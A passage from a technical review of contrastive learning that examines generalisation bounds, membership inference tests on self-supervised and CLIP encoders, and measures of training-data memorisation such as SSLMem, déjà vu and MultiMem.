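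In SimCLR, however, both views come from the same photograph. The partner's vector then depends on the anchor, so the proof cannot replace it with the class average. Without the assumption, two encoders can have the same contrastive loss and very different classification accuracy. Suppose an encoder gives all views of an image the same vector, and images of the same class have neighbouring vectors. Shuffling the vectors among the images at random doesn't change the average loss if all images are equally likely to appear as anchors and negatives, because the loss depends only on which vectors exist, not on which image has which. But the shuffle scatters the classes as randomly as the look-up encoder does, so a linear classifier is of no use. The training loss and the population loss both stay the same, so no bound on the gap between them could distinguish the two encoders.

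An encoder with a lower contrastive loss can classify worse, even when partners come from the same class. Arora and colleagues give examples in which minimizing the contrastive loss selects an encoder that maps every input to zero over one that separates the classes perfectly. Suppose an encoder outputs two coordinates. The first is 1 for gulls and −1 for lorries, and the second is 10 or −10, depending on whether the gull or lorry faces left or right. The class averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and a classifier that uses them makes no mistakes. But a gull facing left is more similar to a lorry facing left than to a gull facing right. With one random negative and the hinge loss, which is zero only if the similarity to the partner exceeds the similarity to the negative by at least 1, the contrastive loss is about 50. An encoder that outputs zero for everything has a loss of 1. The problem depends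 on which encoders are available, since a more flexible family would contain one that ignores direction and is better than both.

### Negatives from the anchor's own class

The term q accounts for the harm from treating images of the same class as negatives. With N equally common classes, the probability that at least one of k negatives belongs to the anchor's class is 1 − (1 − 1/N)ᵏ.

In *Investigating the Role of Negatives in Contrastive Representation Learning*, Ash, Goel and colleagues (2021) weigh this drawback against a benefit of more negatives, which is that they cover more of the classes a classifier must tell apart. Their bound on the classification loss subtracts the probability of such a collision from the contrastive loss, then multiplies the result by a factor that first falls and then rises as k grows. The factor is smallest when k is about equal to the number of classes. For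 100 classes, it is roughly 2,000 with one negative, 60 with 100 negatives and tens of thousands with 1,000.

Ash and colleagues' experiments on text broadly agreed with this prediction. Performance improved up to a certain k and then declined, and the best k depended on the number of concepts in the data. The results for images were less clear, and changing k sometimes had little effect on performance. Ash and colleagues suspect that data augmentation, which the theory leaves out, explains much of the discrepancy.

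SimCLR is hard to reconcile with the rising part of the curve. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so an anchor with 8,190 random negatives will have about eight from its own class, and fewer than one anchor in 3,000 will have none. Yet the encoder learns useful features. One explanation is that, as with the clustered cars, the encoder can move the anchor away from these eight images by changing the image-specific part of the anchor's vector and keeping the part that the whole class shares.

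### From contrastive loss to retrieval

Li and colleagues use a different measure of success, the probability that a relevant item scores higher than an irrelevant one. They prove that a scoring function with the lowest possible population loss also ranks items as well as possible. For other scoring functions, they limit the shortfall. In the usual units, without the extra factor of τ in their loss, the limit is

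$$
\text{best ranking probability} - \text{actual ranking probability} \;\le\; \sqrt{2 \times \text{excess loss}}
$$

The excess loss is the difference between the function's population loss and the lowest possible loss. An excess of 0.005 guarantees a ranking probability within ten percentage points of the best possible, but an excess of 0.5 or more gives no guarantee about this probability. The lowest possible loss depends on the unknown distribution of the data, so the excess cannot be calculated from a held-out loss alone. An encoder that uses cosine similarities and has few dimensions may also be unable to reach the lowest possible loss.

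The inequality guarantees good ranking when the excess loss is low, but a model with a high excess loss can still rank well. It is therefore consistent with the results of Char and colleagues, whose larger text encoders had a higher held-out loss but found the right caption more often.

The training pairs define what counts as "relevant" here. For CLIP, it is an image's own caption, which is close to what a search engine needs, while for SimCLR it is another view of the same photograph. The encoder with shuffled vectors would rank these views perfectly but could not distinguish a gull from a lorry. Arora and colleagues obtain a result about classes because they assume that the training pairs already reflect those classes.

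### Why the bounds cannot locate a turning point

Held-out loss starts to rise when the gap grows faster than the training loss falls. Predicting when this happens requires knowing how fast the gap grows during training, which an upper bound doesn't show. A gap that stays at zero and one that grows quickly can both lie below the same bound, especially when the bound is 84 and the loss can't exceed 13.

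Most of these bounds also apply to all encoders in the family at once, so they don't depend on the number of epochs. Whiteley's bound comes closest to including training time, because it depends on the largest distance that the weights can move from their starting point. Stopping training early reduces this distance and therefore the penalty, which fits the common view that early stopping limits overfitting. But the penalty grows with this distance from the first step, even while held-out loss is still falling. It is also proportional to the square root of the number of weights per training example when the other quantities are fixed, and Whiteley acknowledges that for wide or deep networks the bound may be too loose to be informative unless n is very large. Rabin and colleagues' ResNet-18 has more than 500 weights per image, so the bound could not have predicted that its validation loss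 would start to rise at about epoch 500.

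## Telling training examples from unseen ones

Membership inference means deciding from a model's outputs whether an example was in its training set. Researchers mostly study it as a threat to privacy, but it is also a test for overfitting. The tester computes a score for each example, such as its contrastive loss, and labels the example a member if the score falls on one side of a threshold. If members and held-out examples come from the same source and the encoder treats them alike, their scores have the same distribution. Any threshold then labels the same share of each group as members, so no test can do better than guessing. If members and held-out examples come from the same source and a test still does better than guessing by more than chance allows, training must have changed how the encoder treats its members.

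The *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of members that the test labels as members, and the *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of non-members that it wrongly labels as members. With equal numbers of each,

$$
\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}{2}
$$

Membership inference can reveal differences that the generalisation gap misses, because the gap is only a difference between average losses. If training lowered the loss on half of the training examples and raised it equally on the other half, the gap would be zero, but the losses on training and unseen examples would still be distributed differently. A failed membership test is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a different score might have separated the two groups.

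### Similarities among ten views

EncoderMI, a method from Liu and colleagues, makes n random views of an image, ten by default, and computes the cosine similarity between the encoder's outputs for every pair. This gives n(n − 1)/2 similarities, or 45 for ten views. If the encoder has overfitted, these should be higher for training images than for unseen ones.

The score is closely related to the alignment term, because the average of the 45 similarities estimates the image's expected positive similarity, and dividing that average by −τ estimates the alignment term. The score includes no negatives, so it cannot detect overfitting in how the encoder separates different images. It also uses the encoder's output, not the projection head's.

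To find out what members' similarities look like, Liu and colleagues train a "shadow" encoder on 10,000 images of their own. They compute the 45 similarities for each of these images and for each of 10,000 others, then fit a classifier to tell the two groups apart. They then apply the classifier to similarities from the target encoder. One variant feeds the sorted similarities into a small neural network, another treats them as an unordered set, and the simplest applies a threshold to their average.

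Liu and colleagues trained each target encoder, a ResNet-18, with MoCo for 1,600 epochs on only 10,000 images. In the table, the lower accuracy in each range is for a shadow encoder that differs from the target in data source, architecture and training method, and the higher is for one that matches it in all three.

| Variant | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted similarities | 86.2–91.4% | 81.9–90.1% |
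| Unordered set | 78.1–83.1% | 80.4–86.2% |
| Threshold on the average | 82.1–86.6% | 81.3–88.7% |

On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the variant with sorted similarities reached 88.7–96.5%. The STL-10 comparison is less well controlled than the others because its members came from the dataset's unlabelled images, which show a wider range of objects than the labelled images used as non-members.

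A threshold on the average alignment does nearly as well as the neural network, so most of the evidence of membership is in that average. But these encoders were easy to attack because they had about 1,100 weights per training image, twice as many as in Rabin and colleagues' SimCLR run. On STL-10, Liu and colleagues found that the test became less accurate as the training set grew.

In one of their experiments, augmentation seemed to increase memorisation, but the result may reflect the sensitivity of the membership test more than memorisation itself. They began with an encoder trained only with blurring, then trained others with greyscale conversion, cropping, flipping and colour changes added one at a time. The membership test became more accurate with each addition, as did a downstream classifier. However, the tester's views always included all four of the added alterations. An encoder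 that has never learned to match a colour photograph with its greyscale copy may fail to do so even for images it was trained on, which would make memorised images harder to detect.

### Early stopping and its cost

As training went on, the average similarity between views rose for training examples and fell for unseen ones. If the encoder had only been trading alignment for separation, similarity would have fallen for the training examples too, so overfitting is the better explanation here. Rabin and colleagues did not make this comparison, and they used a different method and dataset, but the result makes their account of their own run more plausible.

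Liu and colleagues then tested early stopping as a defence. Stopping sooner made the membership test less accurate, but it also reduced the accuracy of a classifier built on the encoder. The classifier was trained on 10,000 labelled images that the encoder had not trained on, which avoids the mismatch that complicates Qiang and colleagues' results. During this run, the encoder's treatment of members and non-members became more different while its output became more useful for new images, so stopping at the first sign of membership leakage would have produced a worse encoder.

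In *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of early stopping on supervised classifiers differed between two datasets. They measured leakage by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a random training example is scored as more likely to be from the training set than a random unseen example. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On a table of shopping records, early stopping raised test accuracy from 87.5% to 89.6% and lowered the AUC from 0.573 to 0.551. On CIFAR-10 it changed almost nothing, because the network had already fitted nearly all of its training images by the time training stopped.

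### Three versions of MoCo

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Better Features Mean Greater Risks*, tested whether better encoders reveal more about which images they were trained on. They trained MoCo versions 1, 2 and 3 on 20,000 images for 2,000 epochs and compared several membership tests. The tester learned from 2,000 known members (training images) and 2,000 known non-members, then classified 8,000 more of each.

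Their own method uses the *p-norm* of the encoder's output vector, which for p = 2 is its ordinary length. In a ResNet-50 trained with MoCo v2, they found that vectors for non-members were longer on average than those for members. The method fits one bell curve to the lengths for known members and another to those for known non-members, then assigns each new image to the curve that makes its length more likely. It needs one query per image, compared with ten for EncoderMI. Training can affect the length of the encoder's output even though the contrastive loss compares only the directions of the projected vectors, because the head computes those vectors from that output.

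The table gives the accuracy of both methods on ResNet-50 encoders:

| Dataset | Test | MoCo v1 | MoCo v2 | MoCo v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Vector length | 49.6% | 72.3% | 90.7% |
| | EncoderMI | 49.4% | 60.7% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Vector length | 49.6% | 76.5% | 96.8% |
| | EncoderMI | 51.2% | 62.7% | 94.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Vector length | 50.1% | 76.9% | 98.2% |
| | EncoderMI | 50.7% | 58.3% | 96.5% |

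Sun and colleagues conclude that encoders trade privacy for utility. They measured utility with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each test image according to the training images with the most similar vectors. Their results for smaller networks on CIFAR-100 don't fit this conclusion so well:

| Network | Measure | MoCo v1 | MoCo v2 | MoCo v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Classification | 42.7% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
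| | EncoderMI | 50.0% | 59.2% | 74.7% |
| ViT-Small (a transformer) | Classification | 41.6% | 50.9% | 56.2% |
| | EncoderMI | 51.8% | 51.5% | 62.2% |

Between versions 2 and 3, the ResNet-18 became no better at classification, but EncoderMI became 15.5 points more accurate. Between versions 1 and 2, ViT-Small improved by 9.3 points at classification without any increase in leakage. Quality and leakage can therefore change separately, and some other difference between the versions must explain at least part of the pattern.

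Many differences between the versions could explain the difference in leakage. Version 2 adds stronger alterations and a deeper head. Version 3 adds another small network after the encoder, replaces the queue of 16,384 negatives with the other images in a batch of 512, and uses both views of each image as anchors. Because each image is an anchor twice as often per epoch, 2,000 epochs involve more repetition in version 3 than in version 2. To isolate the effect of encoder quality, an experimenter would have to change one component at a time or compare encoders of equal quality. Larger networks of the same type also classified better and leaked more, but their extra weights could have caused both.

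The results for version 1 also conflict with those of Liu and colleagues. EncoderMI was about 91% accurate on their MoCo v1 encoder for CIFAR-10, but no better than guessing on the one Sun and colleagues trained. Sun and colleagues used a training set twice as large, which should make the test harder but seems unlikely to remove the whole signal. They also used a larger network on CIFAR-10, a smaller queue than MoCo's default and a different way of training the inference classifier. Until someone explains the conflict, version 1 is a doubtful baseline for the rise in leakage.

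Sun and colleagues also applied their method to encoders that MoCo's developers had trained on ImageNet, and reached up to 77.9% accuracy. The members were ImageNet photographs and the non-members came from CIFAR-100, whose images are only 32 pixels wide, so blur alone could make the lengths of the vectors differ. ImageNet's validation images would have been much better non-members.

### A few exposed examples behind a small average

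The average difference between members' and non-members' scores is a poor measure of how easily the most exposed members can be identified. Suppose non-members' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Training one encoder raises every member's score by 0.05. Training another raises the scores of 1% of members by 5 and leaves the rest unchanged. The average difference is 0.05 in both cases.

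| | All members raised by 0.05 | 1% of members raised by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible accuracy, balanced set | 51.0% | 50.5% |
| TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | 0.12% | 1.07% |
| Share of flagged examples that are members | 54% | 91% |

With a strict threshold, the tester can find almost all of the second encoder's exposed members and be right about nine times in ten, but does little better than chance on the first encoder. Accuracy on a balanced set does not show this difference and even makes the second encoder look slightly safer, so it should be read together with the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate.

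A low false-positive rate also matters when members are rare. With a fully matched shadow encoder, EncoderMI found 93.5% of members on CIFAR-10, and its published precision implies that it also flagged about 10% of non-members. If only one image in a hundred were a member, about 92% of the flagged images would be non-members.

Sun and colleagues list true-positive rates (TPR) at a false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.1%, but each figure in their CIFAR-100 comparison equals 0.1% times precision/(1 − precision). On a balanced set, that fraction is TPR divided by FPR at the usual threshold. These figures therefore contain no new information about the members with the most extreme scores.

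Khalil and colleagues examined the training examples, or members, that remained easy to identify in a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with dropout and a penalty on large weights. These measures raised test accuracy from 87.9% to 91.8% and reduced the AUC for telling members from non-members from 0.603 to 0.560. The researchers then set the threshold so that only 1% of non-members passed. Most of the members that passed were unusual for their class, such as a cat behind a red net and a tiny bird in a blue sky. Maps of the pixels that influenced the classifier's decisions often highlighted irrelevant details, including the net.

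Khalil and colleagues describe this model as not overfitted, although its accuracy was still eight points higher on training images than on test images. The result is also from supervised training, but the same pattern is plausible in contrastive encoders, because memorising an image lowers the loss most when general features match its views poorly.

But EncoderMI's score could miss these images. If memorisation raises the similarity between two views of an odd photograph from 0.3 to 0.8, the photograph still scores lower than an easy non-member at 0.9. Scores that compare two encoders avoid this problem by measuring the change for each image.

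### Tests on CLIP

Liu and colleagues also applied EncoderMI to OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data are secret. They searched Google and Flickr for the names of everyday objects and collected 1,000 images from each site as likely members. To get images that were certain to be non-members, they downloaded 2,000 more from each site and pasted them together in pairs. Accuracy was between 66% and 75%, and they concluded that CLIP had overfitted.

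This conclusion does not follow, because random crops of a gull pasted next to a lorry may show the gull in one view and the lorry in the other. Their similarity should then be low for almost any encoder, including one that has never seen either photograph. The likely members may also not have been in the training data, since nobody outside OpenAI could check. A useful control would run the same test on an encoder known not to have trained on any of the images. If its accuracy were also about 70%, the test would be detecting the pasting rather than membership.

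*OpenLVLM-MIA* (Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues, 2025) shows how serious such differences can be. It examines a benchmark for models that describe images, in which the members were training photographs and the non-members were Flickr photographs taken after training. Without using the target model, a linear classifier trained on vectors from DINOv2, an unrelated image network, distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.949. *Single-Sample Black-Box Membership Inference Attack against Vision-Language Models* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.821 on these Flickr photographs, lower than the linear classifier's.

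Miyamoto and colleagues then built a better-matched benchmark for a captioning model based on OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP with public training data. The DINOv2 classifier's AUC fell to between 0.515 and 0.583, and ten membership tests scored between 0.407 and 0.527. With 1,000 images in each group, 0.407 is too far below 0.5 to be chance, although the researchers describe the results as random guessing. That score came from the training stage with the least well-matched images, so a remaining difference between the sources may explain it. Because the tests used the probabilities of words in the captions rather than similarities between vectors, their failure does not show that the OpenCLIP encoder memorised nothing.

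To identify training examples, Ko, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Membership Inference Attacks Against Large-Scale Multi-Modal Models*, measured the similarity between an image's vector and its caption's vector, which is the alignment term without the temperature. On three OpenCLIP models trained on LAION, which has 400 million image-caption pairs from the web, the AUC was between 0.75 and 0.79. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the test found only 5% to 8% of the training pairs. The largest model had the highest AUC but the lowest true-positive rate.

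Here too, members and non-members came from different collections. LAION's makers had used an earlier CLIP model to discard pairs with low similarity, so its pairs should have high similarity even under a model that has not trained on them. This filtering cannot fully explain the result, because the AUC was still between 0.67 and 0.70 for models trained on CC12M, when LAION pairs were among the non-members. Training on a collection evidently raises the similarity of its pairs, but it may do the same for all pairs of that general kind, not just those used in training. Comparing the training pairs with held-out pairs from CC12M itself, like those that Char and colleagues set aside, would separate the two effects.

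Ko and colleagues' strongest method trains a classifier on the image and caption vectors of known non-members and of presumed members, which are pairs with unusually high similarity. It found 72% to 76% of LAION members at a false-positive rate of 1%. Because it learns from the vectors themselves, it could also learn to tell one collection from another.

Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran a newer test in *Membership Inference for Contrastive Pre-training Models with Text-only PII Queries*. They trained their own CLIP models because they consider membership labels for public ones unreliable. They added photographs and names of 100 celebrities to CC3M and kept 100 other celebrities as non-members. On a ResNet-50 model trained with one photograph per person, Ko and colleagues' strongest method found only 29% of members, and its precision implies that it wrongly flagged about 15% of non-members.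 Unlike the earlier task, this one concerned people rather than individual pairs, but the drop is what one would expect if the earlier success depended partly on differences between collections.

Cheng and colleagues' own method needs only a person's name. Starting from random noise, it adjusts an image until the image's vector is as similar as possible to the name's vector, and repeats this many times. If, compared with results for gibberish, the final similarities are high and the image vectors are close to one another, it labels the name a member. On ResNet-50 models, it was 91.7% accurate when each member had one training photograph and 90.3% when each had 75. With only 200 people, that difference could be due to chance.

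If the result came from memorised faces, 75 photographs should give a stronger signal than one. The encoder may instead have learned to recognise the name, or one photograph may be enough to memorise a face. On ViT-B/32, a transformer, accuracy was only 68.4% and 69.5%. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to better generalisation. These models were also trained on CC3M, which is less than a hundredth the size of CLIP's training set.

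## Encoders trained with and without a given example

Distinguishing a memorised image from an easy one requires a second encoder that never trained on the image. The second encoder shows how similar the embeddings of the image's views would be without training on that image.

### A memorisation score for one image

Wang, Kaleem and colleagues turn this comparison into a score called SSLMem. Let f be an encoder trained on a dataset that includes image x, and g an encoder trained on the same dataset without x. If x′ and x″ are two random views of the image, then

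$$
\mathrm{SSLMem}(x) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x') - g(x'')\rVert \;-\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x') - f(x'')\rVert
$$

Each term is the distance between the encoder's outputs for the two views, averaged over random views and repeated training runs. The outputs are first scaled to length 1, so a cosine similarity of s corresponds to a distance of √(2 − 2s). A positive score means the outputs for the two views are closer together in the encoder trained on the image.

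Take two photographs from the bird archive, with invented similarities:

| Photograph | Similarity without training on it (g) | Similarity after training on it (f) | Distance, g | Distance, f | SSLMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gull on a beach | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Pelican behind a red net | 0.30 | 0.80 | 1.18 | 0.63 | 0.55 |

SSLMem is eleven times higher for the pelican, even though the gull's views are more similar in both encoders.

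Training a separate pair of encoders for every image would take far too long, so Wang, Kaleem and colleagues score thousands of images at once. On CIFAR-10, they train two encoders, f and g, on the same 40,000 images. They also train f on the 5,000 candidate images to be scored, and g on 5,000 replacements. Without the replacements, g aligned views less well in general, which would have inflated every candidate's score.

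This shortcut measures the effect of leaving out 5,000 images together. If two candidates are near-copies, both can look memorised because g was trained on neither. If only one had been left out, g could still have learned from the other, and the score would be low.

The groups other than the candidates provide a check. For a masked autoencoder (MAE), the average score was 0.307 for candidates, −0.312 for replacements and −0.001 for shared images, as expected. Test images should also average about 0, but they averaged 0.100. The researchers point out that neither encoder had trained on these images, but that doesn't explain why f would align them better than g. This unexplained shift is a third as large as the candidates' average, which is a reason not to read much into small differences.

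The published scores are also normalized. Wang, Kaleem and colleagues divide every difference by the range between the largest and smallest, so if all the differences for one training method were twice those for another, both methods would have the same published average.

### Which images have high scores

The table shows average scores next to the accuracy of a linear probe. The ImageNet encoders trained on a subset of about 100,000 images.

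| Method | SSLMem, CIFAR-10 | Probe, CIFAR-10 | SSLMem, ImageNet | Probe, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR (ResNet-50) | 0.339 | 77.1% | 0.301 | 66.1% |
| DINO (ResNet-50) | 0.327 | 75.4% | 0.311 | 68.4% |
| DINO (transformer) | 0.334 | 76.1% | 0.309 | 68.2% |
| VICReg | 0.334 | 76.5% | 0.311 | 69.1% |
| MAE (transformer) | 0.307 | 67.4% | 0.271 | 60.4% |

SimCLR is the only contrastive method here, and its memorisation scores are not unusual. The standard deviations are around 0.01, so only MAE clearly differs from the rest. More accurate encoders tend to have higher scores, but one outlying method is weak evidence that memorisation causes accuracy. Larger networks also raise both the score and the accuracy. With SimCLR on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 had a score of 0.315 and an accuracy of 71.1%, compared with 0.350 and 81.2% for a wide ResNet-50.

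Most of the highest-scoring images are atypical. Wang, Kaleem and colleagues explain this by overlapping views, as in the wheel example. If an image's views resemble those of other training images, g learns to align them by training on those neighbours. An outlier has no such neighbours, so an encoder must train on the outlier itself to learn to align its views.

Different self-supervised methods agree only loosely on the ranking. Kendall's tau between them was 0.21 to 0.26, so two methods put 60% to 63% of image pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Noise in individual scores may explain some of the disagreement.

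### Guessing the object from the background

SSLMem shows that training on an image changed its vectors, but it does not show what the encoder stored about the image. Meehan and colleagues test for one kind of stored content, a link between a patch of background and the object in front of it in a particular training photograph. They call this *déjà vu memorisation*.

One encoder is trained on a set A of ImageNet photographs, and a control encoder on a separate set B. The largest piece of background that does not touch the box around the labelled object is cut from each photograph in A. Each encoder's guess at the object's label is the most common label among the 100 photographs in a third, labelled set whose vectors are closest to that of the background. The control encoder's guesses show how well the label can be inferred from the background alone.

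In one photograph of a dam, the background crop contained only water. The photographs nearest to that crop included sea turtles and submarines when the control encoder was used, but all showed dams when the SimCLR encoder had trained on the photograph. In another test, the photographs nearest to a background crop from a badger photograph showed the same species as the training photograph, either European or American, even though ImageNet's labels do not distinguish the two.

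Most of the measurements are for VICReg, which uses no negatives. Of the most confident 1% of guesses with the VICReg encoder, nearly 95% were right. After 1,000 epochs, more than 15% of all the photographs had a correct guess only from the encoder trained on them, and fewer than 5% had one only from the control, which must be luck. Since lucky guesses should be equally common with both encoders, Meehan and colleagues conclude that the first encoder had memorised at least 10% of the photographs.

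The *déjà vu score* is the difference in accuracy between the two encoders, each measured on the 20% of photographs where it is most confident. For VICReg trained on 300,000 photographs, the score rose from under 10 points after 250 epochs to over 30 after 1,000. Increasing the training set from 100,000 to 500,000 photographs made almost no difference to the score, but every run lasted 1,000 epochs, so the number of times each photograph appeared did not change.

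The memorisation score depended heavily on the loss function. It was 8.0 for BYOL, 10.0 for SimCLR and 14.5 for DINO, but over 30 for both VICReg and Barlow Twins. The last two had almost the same linear-probe accuracy as SimCLR, between 54% and 56%, so a threefold difference in this kind of memorisation had little connection with encoder quality.

These scores use the output of the projection head. In VICReg, nearly all the memorisation was in the last two layers of the head, and discarding the head removed most of it. In SimCLR, the encoder's output revealed about as much as the head's. Meehan and colleagues suggest this is because SimCLR's head has fewer layers, which leaves the encoder closer to the loss. Publishing only the encoder may therefore reveal more with SimCLR than with VICReg, even though VICReg scores higher at the head.

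SSLMem and the déjà vu test can also rank methods differently. When Wang, Kaleem and colleagues applied a version of both to CIFAR-10, MAE had the lowest SSLMem of three methods but the highest déjà vu memorisation (27.4%, compared with 25.5% for DINO and 25.2% for VICReg). They suspect that filling in hidden patches teaches MAE to link backgrounds with objects, which is what the déjà vu test measures.

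Both measures need a second encoder, which is impractical to train for large public models. *Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently* (Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much can be inferred from an image's background alone, without any retraining. Its estimates agree closely with one another on average, though not necessarily for each image. The paper also reports that public models typically memorise less than similar models trained on only part of the data.

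### Captions that do not fit their images

*Déjà Vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models* (Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri, 2024) extended the test to models trained on images and captions. It found that these models retain information about individual objects in training images beyond what could be inferred from the caption or general correlations.

*Captured by Captions* adapts the SSLMem approach to such models instead. Its score, CLIPMem, starts with how well a model f matches an image I to its caption T:

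$$
A(f, I, T) = \mathrm{sim}(I, T) - \operatorname{mean}_{t}\,\mathrm{sim}(I, t) - \operatorname{mean}_{i}\,\mathrm{sim}(i, T)
$$

Here t and i are unrelated captions and images that the model has not trained on. Subtracting their similarities keeps a model that makes everything similar from scoring high. CLIPMem is A for a model trained on the pair minus A for a control model that was not, again rescaled by the range.

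The researchers trained CLIP models on about 70,000 captioned photographs from COCO. They shuffled the captions of 500 of the 5,000 candidate pairs. The shuffled pairs had an average CLIPMem of 0.586, compared with 0.440 for the correctly captioned pairs. This makes sense because a control model, trained without the pair, can often match a photograph of a horse with the words "a horse in a field", but only a model trained on the pair could match that photograph with a caption about a kitchen.

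Ordinary data also contains such mismatches. One of the ten most memorised COCO pairs had the caption "I am unable to see an image above". But the correctly captioned pairs still had memorisation scores three-quarters as high as the shuffled ones, so CLIP memorises much more than wrong captions.

### Up to four modalities

Wang, Boenisch and colleagues (2026), in *MultiMem*, extend the comparison to models that also process sound and video. For a sample with several modalities, they measure how well the modalities match one another and subtract how well they match unrelated samples. Apart from a constant that later cancels, this is

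$$
C(x) = \sum_{a<b} \mathrm{sim}(x_a, x_b) \;-\; \frac{1}{2}\,\operatorname{mean}_{h} \sum_{a,b} \mathrm{sim}(x_a, h_b)
$$

where xₐ is the vector for modality a of the sample, and h is a held-out sample. MultiMem is C for a model that trained on the sample, minus C for a control that did not.

Wang, Boenisch and colleagues argue that measuring all modalities together captures more memorisation, because the scores are higher than for single pairs. But the first sum in the formula adds up the pairs instead of averaging them. It has one term for two modalities, three for three and six for four, so the scores may be higher partly because there are more terms.

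The most memorised samples show why the extra modalities matter. In a model for video and text, a clip with a completely dark screen and a caption about hydroponic fluid pressure had the highest memorisation score, 0.529. But the soundtrack mentions fluid pressure, and the clip dropped to 36th place when the researchers trained a model that also used sound. A cartoon called "a character hunting for love" ranked second in that model, because its picture, sound and title have little to do with one another.

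The researchers then tried to reduce memorisation in AudioCLIP, a model for sound, images and text. They trained it on UrbanSound8K, which has 8,732 short recordings, and used spectrograms (pictures of the sounds) as the images. At epoch 80 of 100, they ranked the samples by MultiMem, moved the top 5% into separate batches and added random noise to their vectors until training ended. They also applied the noise to other groups to test whether the choice of samples mattered. Retrieval here means finding the right text among the five best matches for a sound and its image.

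| Samples given noise | MultiMem | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.332 | 36.9% |
| Random | 0.329 | 37.2% |
| Least memorised | 0.338 | 36.1% |
| Highest loss | 0.280 | 39.9% |
| Largest gradients | 0.281 | 40.4% |
| Most memorised | 0.262 | 43.3% |

Adding noise to random samples had almost no effect, so the benefit depends on which samples receive it. Choosing the samples with the highest loss or largest gradients gave about half the improvement and required no control model.

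A second method removes the most memorised samples after training and continues training on the rest for 25 epochs. This reduced MultiMem to 0.282 and raised retrieval to 39.3%. Removing random samples instead gave 37.1% retrieval, so little of the gain came from the extra epochs.

Wang, Boenisch and colleagues report up to 20% less memorisation and up to 8% better retrieval, but the largest effects in their tables differ slightly. When they applied the noise method at three points during training, MultiMem fell by 25%, to 0.250, and retrieval rose by 7.3 percentage points, to 44.2%.

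### Whether memorisation helps or harms

These results seem to contradict the conclusion of Wang, Kaleem and colleagues that memorisation is essential for good performance on downstream tasks. For their main evidence, they removed the 20,000 most memorised images from an ImageNet training set, trained again and measured linear-probe accuracy. Accuracy fell from 68.2% to 58.9%, compared with 62.9% after removing 20,000 random images. Removing memorised images also reduced performance on segmentation and depth estimation more than removing random images did.

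All of these encoders were masked autoencoders, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about contrastive training. The one similar test with SimCLR kept the most memorised images from a set of 25,000. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 63.3% with all the images, 63.8% with the 22,000 most memorised and 59.7% with the 12,000 most memorised. The test did not include random subsets of the same sizes, so these figures do not show whether memorised images improve accuracy more than others.

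One possible reconciliation is that there are two kinds of memorised example. Suppose the bird archive has only three photographs of pelicans. Leaving one out makes the encoder noticeably worse on pelicans, so each gets a high memorisation score, but what the encoder learns from them also helps with new photographs of pelicans. A photograph of a gull captioned "our holiday in Spain" also gets a high score, but learning to match that photograph with its caption helps with nothing else. Memorisation scores do not distinguish these cases, because they measure only how much training on an example changes how the encoder treats that example.

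*Captured by Captions* tested this explanation by removing the most memorised pairs from COCO and retraining. Removing up to 100 of them gave higher linear-probe accuracy than removing random pairs. The advantage then shrank and became a disadvantage somewhere between 400 and 800 removals. Each larger set of removed pairs includes the smaller ones, so the pairs after the first few hundred must have been more valuable than random ones. This would be expected if mismatched pairs rank highest and rare but valid pairs come next.

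A test with known errors supports this. The researchers flipped the labels of 200 images before training a supervised classifier, then removed images in order of memorisation. Accuracy peaked at about 200 removals. They did not repeat this removal test on the 500 shuffled captions in CLIP, so the evidence for contrastive training is still indirect.

Even without captions, valid examples are not always useful. In *Difficult Examples Hurt Unsupervised Contrastive Learning*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) trained SimCLR with a loss that left out pairs of images that were fairly similar but probably from different classes. Accuracy rose from 88.3% to 89.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 69.6% to 71.1% on Tiny-ImageNet. A photograph of a cat that looks like a dog is valid, but training on it can pull the two classes together. They chose these pairs by similarity, not memorisation, and the two criteria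 may pick out different images, because an image near the border between two classes has many close neighbours, while a highly memorised one tends to have few.

The choice of measure explains another part of the conflict. In a separate experiment, Wang, Boenisch and colleagues added noise to the vectors of all AudioCLIP samples in all three modalities, and reported both MultiMem and SSLMem:

| | Without noise | With noise |
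|---|---|---|
| MultiMem, all modalities | 0.332 | 0.264 |
| SSLMem, sound | 0.188 | 0.236 |
| SSLMem, images | 0.191 | 0.262 |
| SSLMem, text | 0.210 | 0.269 |
| Retrieval | 36.9% | 43.1% |

MultiMem fell by a fifth while SSLMem rose by between 26% and 37%. Judged by SSLMem alone, better retrieval went with more memorisation, as in 2024, but judged by MultiMem alone, it went with less. SSLMem compares views within one modality, whereas MultiMem mostly measures how closely the encoder ties together the modalities of one sample, so an intervention can lower MultiMem while raising SSLMem.

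Adding noise to every sample raised retrieval to 43.1%, almost the same as the 43.3% from adding noise to only the most memorised 5%. This also weakens the case for targeting those samples, although the targeted method may still need less computation.

None of these experiments changed memorisation alone:

| Change | Memorisation | Downstream result | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private training, which limits each image's influence (MAE) | SSLMem 0.307 → 0.107 | Probe 69.4% → 33.7% | Noise disrupts all learning |
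| Five captions per image instead of one (CLIP) | CLIPMem 0.438 → 0.423 | Probe 63.1% → 64.9% | The text describes each image more fully |
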